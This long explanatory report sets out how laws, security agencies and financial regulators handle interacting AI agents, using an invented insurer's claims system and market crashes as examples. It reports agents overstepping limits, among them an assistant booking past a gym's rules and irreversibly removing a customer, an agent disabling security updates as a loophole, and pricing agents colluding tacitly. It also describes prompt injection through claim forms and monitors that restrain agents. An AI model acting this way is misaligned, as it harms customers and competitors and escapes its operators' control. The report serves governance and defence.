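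The draft rule on linked agents is the closest the Act comes to treating a group of agents as a unit. It works well inside the insurer, where one firm decides what the five agents are for, but less well across the repair network, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider has specified. Each provider specifies a purpose only for its own agent, so the network has no specified purpose unless a company such as a marketplace operator sets the agents up to work together.

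Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems, and the provider's technical documentation must describe how the system interacts with other AI. Maran and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

Systems already in use when the high-risk rules start will stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Whether an agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether regulators count a new tool or a new underlying model as a significant change.

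### Security duties on software makers

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU, whatever the product does. A manufacturer must assess security risks, release the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, check components from other suppliers, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period. The duty to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents began in September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

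The makers of the quoting products will have to comply with the Act if they sell software that EU garages install. The insurer's own agents fall outside it because the insurer doesn't put them on the market. It's less clear whether the Act covers the vendor's assessment agent. The Act covers remote processing that a product needs to work, but generally not stand-alone online services. The vendor's servers would probably count as part of a product if they ran behind an app it supplied for photographing cars, but probably not if the insurer's system calls the vendor's service over the internet.

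A few of the requirements cover a product's effects on other systems. One is that makers must limit the harm a product does to the availability of services on other devices and networks. A quoting agent that crashed the shared calendar by flooding it with requests might breach this rule. The Act covers security rather than business judgement, so an agent that sent well-formed but absurd quotes would not breach it.

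### Proving a defect when several agents contributed

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. According to the European Parliament's summary, it extends the definition of "product" to software and applies to products that enter the market or service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into their own law. British claimants will still depend on negligence law and the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which doesn't mention software.

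The directive covers only some kinds of damage. *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists death, bodily injury, property damage and loss of data. If the insurer underpays a claimant by £2,000, the claimant has suffered none of these and has to rely on the insurance contract.

Suppose instead that a driver in Ireland gets her car back from the garage with a bent chassis. The assessment agent had labelled the damage cosmetic based on photographs. The garage's agent normally adds a chassis inspection to its quotes, but left it out because the insurer's agent had already classified the damage. A week later, the car veers off the road and she is badly hurt.

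The driver can sue the makers of both agents without establishing which one was at fault. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order them to disclose evidence such as logs and test results. The law firm Reed Smith explains that if a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes its product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is likely. If both products were defective and contributed to her injury, she can recover the full amount from either maker.

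Each maker will reply that its agent worked as designed. The assessment agent reads photographs, and its maker may have warned in the instructions that photographs can't reveal a bent chassis. The quoting agent avoided what looked like a duplicate inspection. But the directive requires a court to consider the foreseeable effect on a product of other products that people are likely to connect to it. The driver can therefore argue that a quoting agent is unsafe if it drops an inspection because it relied on an unknown agent's assessment.

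She still has to persuade the court that at least one of the products was defective. If the court finds that the two products were acceptable separately but dangerous together, it could hold that each was defective because its maker should have foreseen the combination, or dismiss the claim. Courts haven't decided this yet, since the directive is only now taking effect. An ordinary claim against the garage for a careless repair might be simpler.

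The insurer could also be a defendant, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a firm that develops a product for its own use. As Reed Smith point out, a firm can also count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product after its release, including through a software update or an AI-driven change.

### Who answers for personal data

Data protection law in the EU and the UK distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on a controller's behalf. Organisations hold these roles, not the agents they use. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that controllers must be able to show that they comply, but that responsibility in agent systems is often spread over many actors and components.

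The insurer is the controller of its claim file. The vendor that runs the assessment agent is a processor while it uses the photographs only as the insurer instructs. If the vendor trains its next product on the photographs for its own benefit, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. A garage that receives a driver's name and address to arrange a repair will usually be a controller in its own right.

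Organisations that jointly decide why and how personal data is processed are joint controllers. In Fashion ID (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. By analogy, if the insurer's calendar displayed customers' names, the insurer might share responsibility for exposing them to 200 garages, but not for a garage's later use of them for marketing.

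The shared claim file is a problem even inside the insurer, because all five agents can read the whole file although the payment agent needs little more than an amount and a bank account. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) advises giving agents data on a need-to-know basis, as with employees, to comply with the UK's rule against using more personal data than necessary.

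EU law also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, and usually requires safeguards such as human review. It can be hard to tell which agent in a chain made the decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, about a German credit-scoring agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. So if the payment agent blocks every claim above a certain fraud score, the fraud agent's score may be the decision that the law restricts. The UK relaxed its version of this rule in 2025 but kept the right to contest a decision and to obtain human intervention.

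In autumn 2026 the UK's Information Commission opened a call for evidence for a statutory code on agentic AI. British courts must take such codes into account where relevant, so the code could settle some of these questions about roles. The European Commission and the EU's data protection board are planning joint guidelines on how the AI Act fits with data protection law.

### Pricing agents and competition law

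Unlike most of the laws in the table, competition law directly concerns what firms do to and with one another. It forbids competitors to agree on prices, or to coordinate in looser ways that have the same purpose. But a firm may watch its rivals' prices and respond to them. When such responses keep prices high without agreement or contact, economists call the result tacit collusion. Agents may be better at this than people. Lewis Silkin, summarising a paper by four UK regulators, report that agents built on language models have settled on prices above the competitive level in simulated markets without being told to.

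If the garages' owners agreed on a minimum labour rate and had their agents apply it, they would be running an ordinary cartel. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined an online poster seller for an agreement of this kind with another seller, which they carried out with pricing software. If the agents merely learned from the calendar that customers accept higher quotes in busy weeks, the garages have probably broken no law, even though drivers and the insurer pay more.

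The shared calendar could produce cases between these two. In Eturas (2016), the operator of an online booking system messaged the travel agencies using it about a cap on discounts. The Court of Justice held that a court could presume that an agency which knew of the message had joined the scheme, unless the agency distanced itself, for example by objecting. A garage whose AI agent received a similar message might argue that no human there knew about it. That defence may fail, because companies are often liable for what their employees arrange without telling management. Courts have yet to settle how far the same applies to AI agents.

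The insurer could easily reduce this risk by letting each garage see only its own slots in the calendar. This would remove all 19,900 links between garages from the insurer's map and give the garages' agents less information to coordinate with.

### What consumer law adds

A business is responsible for what its agent tells consumers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The insurer should expect to be held responsible in the same way if its intake agent wrongly tells a policyholder that a claim is too late.

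The CMA published guidance for businesses that deploy agents in March 2026 and issued more in October. It can fine firms up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. According to Lewis Silkin, personal agents must meet the minimum standards of quality and fitness for purpose in the Consumer Rights Act 2015, so customers also have rights against the suppliers of these agents. If a personal agent fills in the wrong date and the insurer rejects the claim, the customer may have a case against the agent's supplier. Garages generally don't have these protections because they are businesses.

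### American and Chinese rules

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general-purpose models. California's has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027. All three require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires audits.

None of these laws applies to a firm merely because it deploys an agent. California's law, for example, imposes its main duties only on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A big insurer could meet the revenue threshold but would not come near the computing threshold. The laws may still help deployers, because an insurer choosing a model can read the developer's published framework. A US deployer's own duties come from other sources, such as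 consumer protection law, privacy law and the rules of its industry.

China regulates companies that offer generative AI to the public, including with rules on security and on labelling AI-generated content. It also plans to govern the links between agents. *AI代理治理成新焦點 全球加速部署問責與信任機制* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a plan for a unified identity management system for all agents, together with a seven-part national standard on how agents connect across domains. Chinese national standards can be mandatory or recommended, so a firm operating there has to check which parts bind it.

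### Does existing law suffice?

Many officials think existing law is enough to govern AI agents. The Commission considers the AI Act's definitions wide enough to cover them, and the UK regulators whose paper Lewis Silkin discusses regard current frameworks as adequate. Mohanty is more cautious, expecting existing rules to deal with emerging risks in many cases but seeing a need for coordinated action in others. There is a good argument for using existing law, because the laws on personal data, cartels and misleading statements apply whether a firm acts through a clerk or an AI agent, and a special statute would need a definition of "agent" that might soon be out of date.

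Lewis Silkin see a tension in the regulators' position, because the regulators' paper also describes harms quite unlike those the frameworks were meant to address, and proposes little beyond more research and discussion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that no major jurisdiction had legislated directly on liability for the actions of autonomous agents by mid-2026. It says courts and lawyers apply older law by analogy, with inconsistent results, and advises deployers to assume they will be liable unless a contract provides otherwise. This account is now a little too pessimistic about injuries in the EU, since the new directive expressly covers software.

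Existing law regulates products and firms, but it also covers some interactions between them. Competition law is about interactions, data protection law follows personal data from one firm to the next, and the Product Liability Directive takes connected products into account. Whether existing law applies depends more on the kind of harm than on whether an interaction caused it. The flour loop between the bakery and its wholesaler shows this. Ordering flour isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act, and the two agents were dealing with each other rather than with people. Neither had a security flaw. Nobody was injured, no personal data changed hands, the firms weren't competitors, and the customers who went without flour were businesses.

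That leaves contract law, which may be enough for the bakery and the wholesaler, who can agree on who bears the loss from a runaway order. Contracts can also be crude. Lewis Silkin report that many large buyers now ban their suppliers from using agents at all, even for internal scheduling that never touches the buyer's data. Better tools may help. According to 葉, the American Arbitration Association and several companies are developing a protocol that would let agents find and verify a transaction's legal terms, including how to resolve a dispute.

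A contract protects people outside it much less. A café that bought its bread from one of the wholesaler's smaller customers would have lost a morning's trade, but it would have had no contract with either company, and English negligence law rarely compensates purely financial losses like this. The two companies therefore have little legal reason to consider the café's losses, and none of the laws in the table would have required them to test their agents together first.

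## Security agencies and their controls for agent systems

The laws above leave the insurer fairly free to decide how to protect its agents. Security bodies can help by publishing catalogues of threats and of controls, the measures that counter them. In some industries security law also imposes binding duties, but the agencies that enforce those duties are rarely the ones that write the catalogues.

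### Advice and enforcement

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that also runs Australia's cyber security centre, can advise private companies but, like NIST, cannot punish them. In the UK, regulators such as Ofcom hold the power to fine under the 2018 network security regulations.

The EU's NIS2 directive requires each member state to name authorities to supervise mainly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. These authorities can inspect an organisation, demand evidence and issue binding instructions. For organisations in the directive's "essential" class, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive's general duties on risk management and incident handling apply to AI agents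 as they do to any other software a covered organisation runs, though it has no special rules for agents.

NIS2 also requires covered organisations to manage the security of their relationships with direct suppliers. A hospital whose agent orders from a drug distributor's agent would have to consider that link, but not the distributor's links with its own suppliers.

The insurer is probably outside NIS2, which lists neither insurance nor car repair among its sectors. The EU has a separate law on the digital security of financial firms. The vendor that runs the assessment agent might count as a cloud or managed service provider, both of which NIS2 lists. The flour wholesaler is more likely to be covered than the insurer, because NIS2 also lists wholesale food distribution.

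A White House task force has discussed getting critical sectors to report attacks that use AI, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026), so American reporting duties may grow.

### How NIST adapts a control to AI

NIST's main catalogue, SP 800-53, contains more than a thousand security and privacy controls, including refinements of other controls. US federal agencies must use it, and many companies choose to. NIST wrote it for computer systems in general and is now adapting it to AI through control overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, refinements and extra guidance produced by tailoring a baseline. A baseline is a ready-made selection from the catalogue for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

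For example, the least privilege control (AC-6) in the general catalogue requires an organisation to give users, and the software acting for them, only the access they need for their tasks. It belongs to the moderate baseline, so the overlay is written for companies that already apply it to staff accounts and ordinary software.

In January 2026, NIST published an outline of an overlay for predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts machine breakdowns or scores job applicants. The outline leaves the requirement in AC-6 unchanged but rewrites its explanation to extend the control to models, data pipelines and non-human identities, including AI agents. Under this explanation, organisations should consider giving each automated component its own identity and limiting it to particular datasets. The control applies throughout a system's life because a component's access needs change. The outline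 also links the control to two attacks in NIST's taxonomy.

Other controls need more specific guidance as well as a new explanation. For example, the general catalogue lets each organisation decide how often to scan for vulnerabilities, but the outline recommends scanning at deployment and after any significant change to the model.

By the same reasoning, the insurer would give its fraud agent an account that can read the claim file but can't release money. The insurer has to work this out for itself because NIST has not yet published an overlay for agents. On 20 October 2026, NIST's web page for the project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed only the 2025 concept paper and the predictive-AI outline. The project, formerly COSAiS, is now called COSIS, after the order on "super intelligence".

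NIST treats single-agent and multi-agent systems as separate cases but plans to cover both in the last of five volumes. It had intended to release drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026, but neither was on NIST's page in October. It plans to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. NIST says companies will be free to use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as suit them.

The multi-agent case may also cover less than its name suggests. NIST describes agents that work in concert and cooperate to achieve complex goals. The insurer's own five agents fit that description, but its negotiation agent and a garage's quoting agent may not, because they work toward different prices. Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni made a similar complaint about a separate NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity, telling SiliconANGLE (2025) that it lacked guidance for systems in which one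 AI directs another.

### What the threat catalogues cover

The fullest official guidance on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, wrote it jointly with the Australians. They sort the risks into five groups:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone else can use its identity.
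- Design and configuration risks include checking an agent's permissions only when it starts up.
- Behaviour risks include loopholes. An agent that has to keep a server running might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and outside services.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct who or what made a decision.

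Several of the agencies' examples involve more than one agent. In one, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, contracts and email, and other agents come to trust whatever it produces. An intruder who takes control of a minor tool then gains the purchasing agent's access, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action. In another, agents keep handing unclear tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources, and some accept others' invented results as true. These failures happen before a malicious tool enters the system.

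The agencies arrange their recommendations by stage, from design to operation. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped instead. If the insurer's system paid large claims unsupervised, much of it would not count as low-risk.

OWASP, a non-profit community of software security specialists, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Some entries concern a single agent, such as hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. Others concern groups of agents, including insecure communication between them, cascading failures and rogue agents. The list is useful for starting a discussion about what could go wrong, but it is a poor guide to how often each problem occurs because its contributors relied heavily on expert judgement.

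NIST published a new draft of its more academic taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), on 9 November and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft classifies attacks by the type of AI, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For example, a claimant who can only upload documents has fewer capabilities than a supplier who trained the model. NIST says this edition focuses on attacks on agents and adds an index of them. With the index, a control can refer to a specific attack, as the outline for AC-6 does.

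These catalogues overlap, partly because the people who write them talk to one another. In a presentation, NIST's Vassilev reported working with OWASP and said that security research on agents was still at an early stage.

| Document | Threats that can come from another organisation | Harm without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Impersonated agents, altered messages, compromised suppliers, and malicious tools or agents with familiar names | Loopholes, errors that spread, and agents that overload a system |
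| OWASP list | Insecure messages between agents, abused identities and tampered components | Cascading failures, which can start with an ordinary mistake |
| NIST draft taxonomy | Attacks through outside content or suppliers, sorted by what the attacker wants and can do | Mostly outside its subject |

None of the documents sorts threats by the organisational boundary they cross. They would put a forged message from another department under the same heading as one from an unknown company, although the insurer could discipline only the department. The insurer therefore has to combine the catalogues with its own map of these boundaries.

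### Choosing controls for the claims system

The insurer can start with the links that lead to a payment, since those could do the most damage. For each link, it uses the catalogues to list what might go wrong. For instance, a claim submitted through the web form could contain hidden instructions that reach all five agents through the claim file. The insurer then picks a control and checks whether it would still work if the party at the other end did nothing.

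A payment limit passes this test because it works no matter who asked for the money. As with the flour orders, a limit on each claim isn't enough. If the payment agent can release up to £5,000 per claim without approval and handles 300 claims in a night, it could pay out £1.5 million before anyone arrives at work. The insurer also needs a cap on the night's total, which would limit the loss from either a fraud or a runaway loop.

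The insurer can also deal with the hidden instructions on its own. It can have the intake agent turn each claim into fixed fields, such as a date and a registration number, and keep the claimant's free text away from the payment agent. This also leaves fewer links on its map.

The Five Eyes agencies suggest that several agents should approve an action of moderate importance, and that a person should also approve the most serious ones. A second agent is a weak check if it runs on the same model as the first. For a £9,000 quote for a car door, for example, an ordinary program that compares the quote with a price list would be a better check.

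| Control | Insurer's own agents | Garages' agents | Customers' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits and human approval for payments | Insurer applies them alone | Insurer applies them alone | Insurer applies them alone |
| Least privilege | Insurer sets every permission | Insurer limits access to its own systems; garages control the rest | Insurer limits what the form accepts |
| Verifiable identity for each agent | Insurer issues the identities | Garages must agree to use them and to protect the keys | Insurer can't require it, so it treats every sender as unknown |
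| Full record of an exchange | Insurer keeps it | Both sides must keep logs with shared case numbers | Insurer has only its own half |
| Tests with the agents together | Insurer runs them | Garages must provide test versions | Insurer has to build stand-ins |

Most items in the garages' column are clauses for the next contract. Garages will agree more readily if the insurer starts with the requests that are easiest for a garage to meet, such as adding a case number to a message. A small garage can't provide a test version of an agent that it rents from a software company, so the insurer would do better to ask the makers of the few quoting products that the 200 garages use.

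The insurer cannot bargain with customers' agents in this way. It could announce that it accepts claims only from identified agents, but a driver hit by its policyholder keeps a valid claim even after using an unidentified one. Without the shared protections that Reid and colleagues describe for the open setting, the insurer can rely only on its own safeguards, such as asking claimants to confirm a settlement in person.

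The last step is to introduce the system gradually, as the agencies advise. The insurer might let the agents settle windscreen claims first while people approve everything else, and extend the agents' authority only if the results justify it. But the Five Eyes agencies concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent system reliably, and they recommend putting containment and reversible actions ahead of efficiency.

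The choice of controls also needs revisiting over time. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

### When every agent behaves as authorised

Suppose the insurer's negotiation agent is instructed to avoid delays. When the repair calendar is nearly full, it reserves slots at three garages for each claim, so that at least one is likely to remain available. Forty claims take up 120 slots. This makes the calendar look fuller, so the agent reserves more slots, and earlier, and drivers wait weeks while garages stand idle. Nobody has attacked the system, and the agent has permission to make every reservation.

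A security team could easily miss this. NIST's overlays aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and here the calendar is accurate, online and visible only to those entitled to see it. The field has also focused on other problems. When NIST asked for advice on securing agents in early 2026, it received more than 80 substantive comments, but *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) notes that the request centred on risks such as adversarial attacks.

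The joint paper on incidents from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA is broader, because its definition of a control incident does not require an adversary. But it does require that an agent compromised the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These policies can be explicit or implicit, so the insurer could argue that "don't reserve slots you won't use" was an implicit one. It is easier to argue this after the damage than to build such a policy into a monitoring system beforehand.

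Security agencies consider more than attackers. The Five Eyes guidance covers agents that find loopholes, and the Australian agency has applied it to a real case. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. No attacker was reported. Because the assistant broke the gym's booking rule, the case is easier to detect than the insurer's empty repair slots.

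Many controls work whether the harm is deliberate or accidental. A cap on reservations, for example, would stop both a vandal and an over-eager agent. Recognizing that a cap is needed is harder, and for this the Five Eyes agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety-engineering method that examines how components interact.

An analyst using STPA starts with the harm to avoid, diagrams who or what controls what, and examines each control action. An action can be unsafe because it is missing, happens when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or stops too soon. The insurer's analyst would ask when reserving a slot could be unsafe in these ways. Reserving a second slot for the same claim is unsafe, and so is holding a slot for days. This suggests allowing one provisional slot per claim and releasing it automatically after two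 hours. The insurer can enforce both rules because it hosts the calendar.

STPA helps less where the insurer lacks that control. If the garages' agents raise their quotes whenever the calendar fills up, the analyst can draw the loop but has to guess how the agents set prices. The obvious remedies would restrict what 200 independent businesses charge, and neither the insurer's security team nor the agencies that recommend STPA can impose them.

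## Sector regulators: finance, health and transport

Only someone with power over all 200 garages could limit how they respond to a shared calendar. In some industries a regulator has this kind of power because firms need its permission to do business. A British insurer has two such regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that the insurer can pay its claims, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how it treats customers.

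### What a licence adds

Authorities that enforce general law mostly act once they suspect a breach, but the FCA and PRA can act earlier. They can demand documents, interview staff and make the insurer pay for an outside expert's review. They can also restrict the insurer's licence to protect customers, for example by barring it from settling claims automatically until the review is finished.

They also know whom to hold responsible. Under the UK's senior managers regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and a regulator can fine a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its accounts to a new computer system run by a sister company, and many customers lost access to their money. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and in 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for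 failing to ensure the supplier was ready. A manager could not expect to avoid responsibility by blaming a vendor's AI agent. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA holds a firm and its senior managers responsible whether the firm built the AI or bought it.

These powers mostly apply only to licensed firms. UK financial law licenses particular activities, such as arranging insurance, and a company that does none of them needs no licence even if its product influences people's financial decisions. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the FCA's board, found that about 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, though few realise that they would have no formal route to compensation.

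Parliament has extended the financial regulators' reach to some large suppliers. Once the Treasury designates a company, such as a cloud provider, as a critical third party, the regulators can set rules for the services it provides to finance. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) quotes the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complaining in April that these powers were "sitting unused". A minister expected the first designations later in the year. The EU moved faster, naming 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025 under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), its law on the digital security of financial firms. Neither scheme is likely to cover a small company that sells quoting software to garages.

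### How markets control interacting algorithms

Exchanges have hosted competing firms' trading algorithms for decades, and regulators there rely on several layers of control.

A pre-trade limit checks an order before it reaches the exchange. A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010 requires brokers to block orders that exceed a credit limit, have obviously wrong prices or sizes, or look like duplicates. The broker must control these checks itself, even when a client's algorithm sends the orders.

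A kill switch cancels an algorithm's outstanding orders and prevents new ones, but it can't undo completed trades. EU rules require every firm that trades by algorithm to have one.

A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone. In the US, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except near the close. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Individual shares also have price bands, and trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of its band.

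The bands are a response to the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to the SEC and the US futures regulator, a fund manager's algorithm began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 that afternoon. It was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster. The flour wholesaler's agent made a similar mistake when it took the bakery's repeat orders for real demand.

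The futures price fell more than 5% in under five minutes. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system then paused trading for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. By then the disruption had reached the stock market, where more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip because the Dow Jones index fell about 9%, less than the 10% required.

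Researchers dispute how much blame the fund deserves. US authorities accused a British trader of adding to the pressure with fake orders, and he later pleaded guilty to market manipulation. The crash may therefore have resulted partly from accidental interactions and partly from deliberate manipulation.

Knight Capital's loss on 1 August 2012 began inside one firm. Knight, a large US broker, was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old program, so the eighth server started running the old program. Knight had earlier moved the function that told this program when a customer's order was complete, so the program kept trading after orders were complete. Within 45 minutes, it had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million and had to be rescued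 by investors.

Knight had some safeguards, but they could not stop the orders. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not set them up as alarms. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block trades. While searching for the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which activated the old program on those servers too.

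A working pre-trade limit would have contained Knight's loss, but it would not have prevented the flash crash, because most firms in the crash traded within their own limits. Only the exchange could see the feedback loop between the firms' trades and interrupt it.

Circuit breakers can also make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced one that halted trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in its first four days, and the second time trading lasted less than half an hour. The regulator then withdrew the circuit breaker. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the halt, and AI agents that had information about the threshold might do the same.

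### What carries over to AI agents

Market controls work partly because of how exchanges are organised. The invented insurer's claims system has only some of the same features.

| Feature | Stock exchange | Insurer and its garages | Customers' agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central venue | Orders pass through the exchange's system | The insurer hosts the calendar, but garages can communicate elsewhere | Only the insurer's web form |
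| Identified members | The exchange admits members, and EU rules require them to record which algorithm made a decision | Contracts name the garages but may not identify their agents | The insurer may not know whether an agent is involved |
| Common clock | EU rules keep the fastest traders within 100 microseconds of standard time | A contract could set one, and accuracy to a second would probably do | Only the insurer's own timestamps |
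| Warning sign | Prices, which everyone can see | The insurer has to choose one, such as the average quote for a bumper | Unusual numbers of similar claims |
| Safe way to stop | Firms cancel unfilled orders | Drivers may wait longer for their cars | The insurer still has to answer the claims |

The insurer could build a circuit breaker into its calendar. If agents had reserved more than 80% of the slots but confirmed fewer than half of those reservations, the calendar could stop accepting automated bookings and send requests to staff. This would interrupt the loop in which the negotiation agent reserves more slots because the calendar looks full.

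A loop that ran through several companies' systems would be much harder to stop, because their operators would have to agree on when to halt and who could give the order. Choosing a warning sign is also harder than in a stock market. A falling share index is fairly easy to interpret, but repair quotes may rise because of collusion, a hailstorm or a shortage of parts.

### What financial regulators say about agents

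British and American regulators started from the position that existing rules apply to AI agents. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert's January 2026 post for FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, states that FINRA's rules are technology-neutral. The post lists types of agent that firms were beginning to explore, including some that devise and execute trading strategies. It warns that agents may exceed their authority, make decisions that are hard to trace, or pursue badly designed goals that harm markets. All of these problems could arise with a single agent, and the post does not discuss interactions between different firms' agents.

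The FCA doesn't plan to write rules specifically for AI either. Firms welcomed this but found it hard to apply the existing rules to new situations, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA therefore published examples of good and poor practice in October 2026, covering the treatment of customers, governance and resilience to disruption.

A month later, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addressed technology providers and social media platforms as well as licensed firms. It also covers links between organisations. As Albu reports, firms should work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA also wants firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent has instructed.

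Mills expects the biggest change to be across the financial system as a whole. Firms that rely on similar models could all act alike, and a fault could spread quickly through interactions between their agents. The review recommends that the FCA build its own AI tools to look for patterns across firms, with human supervisors still making the key decisions. In the speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, FCA chief executive Rathi (2026) predicted that the regulator would use its system-wide powers more often.

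The Bank of England is studying how trading agents might move together. *Agents of change*, a speech by deputy governor Breeden (2026), describes the Bank's experiments with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements. The experiments simulate markets to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding. They may also show whether markets need new safeguards similar to circuit breakers. Breeden said that trading firms, for now, mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

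Breeden and Mills differ somewhat on whether existing rules are enough. Mills considers the framework sound and reports that no firm wanted to change the senior managers regime. Breeden said current frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and considers it unrealistic for a human to approve everything agents do. The two views are partly compatible, because a senior manager can answer for one firm's agents without approving each action. But nobody is responsible for the combined effect of several firms' agents.

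Other authorities have focused on how each firm manages its AI. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed AI guidelines that cover agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities but can't bind them, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI.

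### When compliant agents discriminate together

A lender can apply the same rules to every applicant and still reject far more people from one group. Some fair-lending laws cover this pattern, although in April 2025 the US president ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) examines how the problem could arise among many agents that each pass their own checks. The three researchers work at the AI lab of the bank Santander but don't claim that the bank uses the system they propose.

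Their example concerns thin-file applicants, people with short credit histories. These applicants are as creditworthy as the others, but the lender's estimates of their creditworthiness are less certain. Each agent lowers its estimate to allow for the uncertainty:

adjusted score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

Here λ measures the agent's caution. In the simulation it starts at about 0.3, and the uncertainty is 0.65 for thin-file applicants and 0.30 for everyone else. Suppose an agent estimates two applicants at 0.60 and the pass mark is 0.50. The applicant with a long history scores 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.51 and gets the loan. The thin-file applicant scores 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.405 and doesn't. The agent's own check tests only whether applicants with equal adjusted scores get equal decisions, so it finds nothing wrong.

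The researchers ran 20 simulations of 200 such agents, each lasting 400 rounds. Shared information about losses made all the agents more cautious over time. The gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, even though no agent ever failed its own check. The researchers then added a monitor that measured the overall gap. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, the system reduced some agents' authority and corrected their caution, which kept the gap at 5.2 points.

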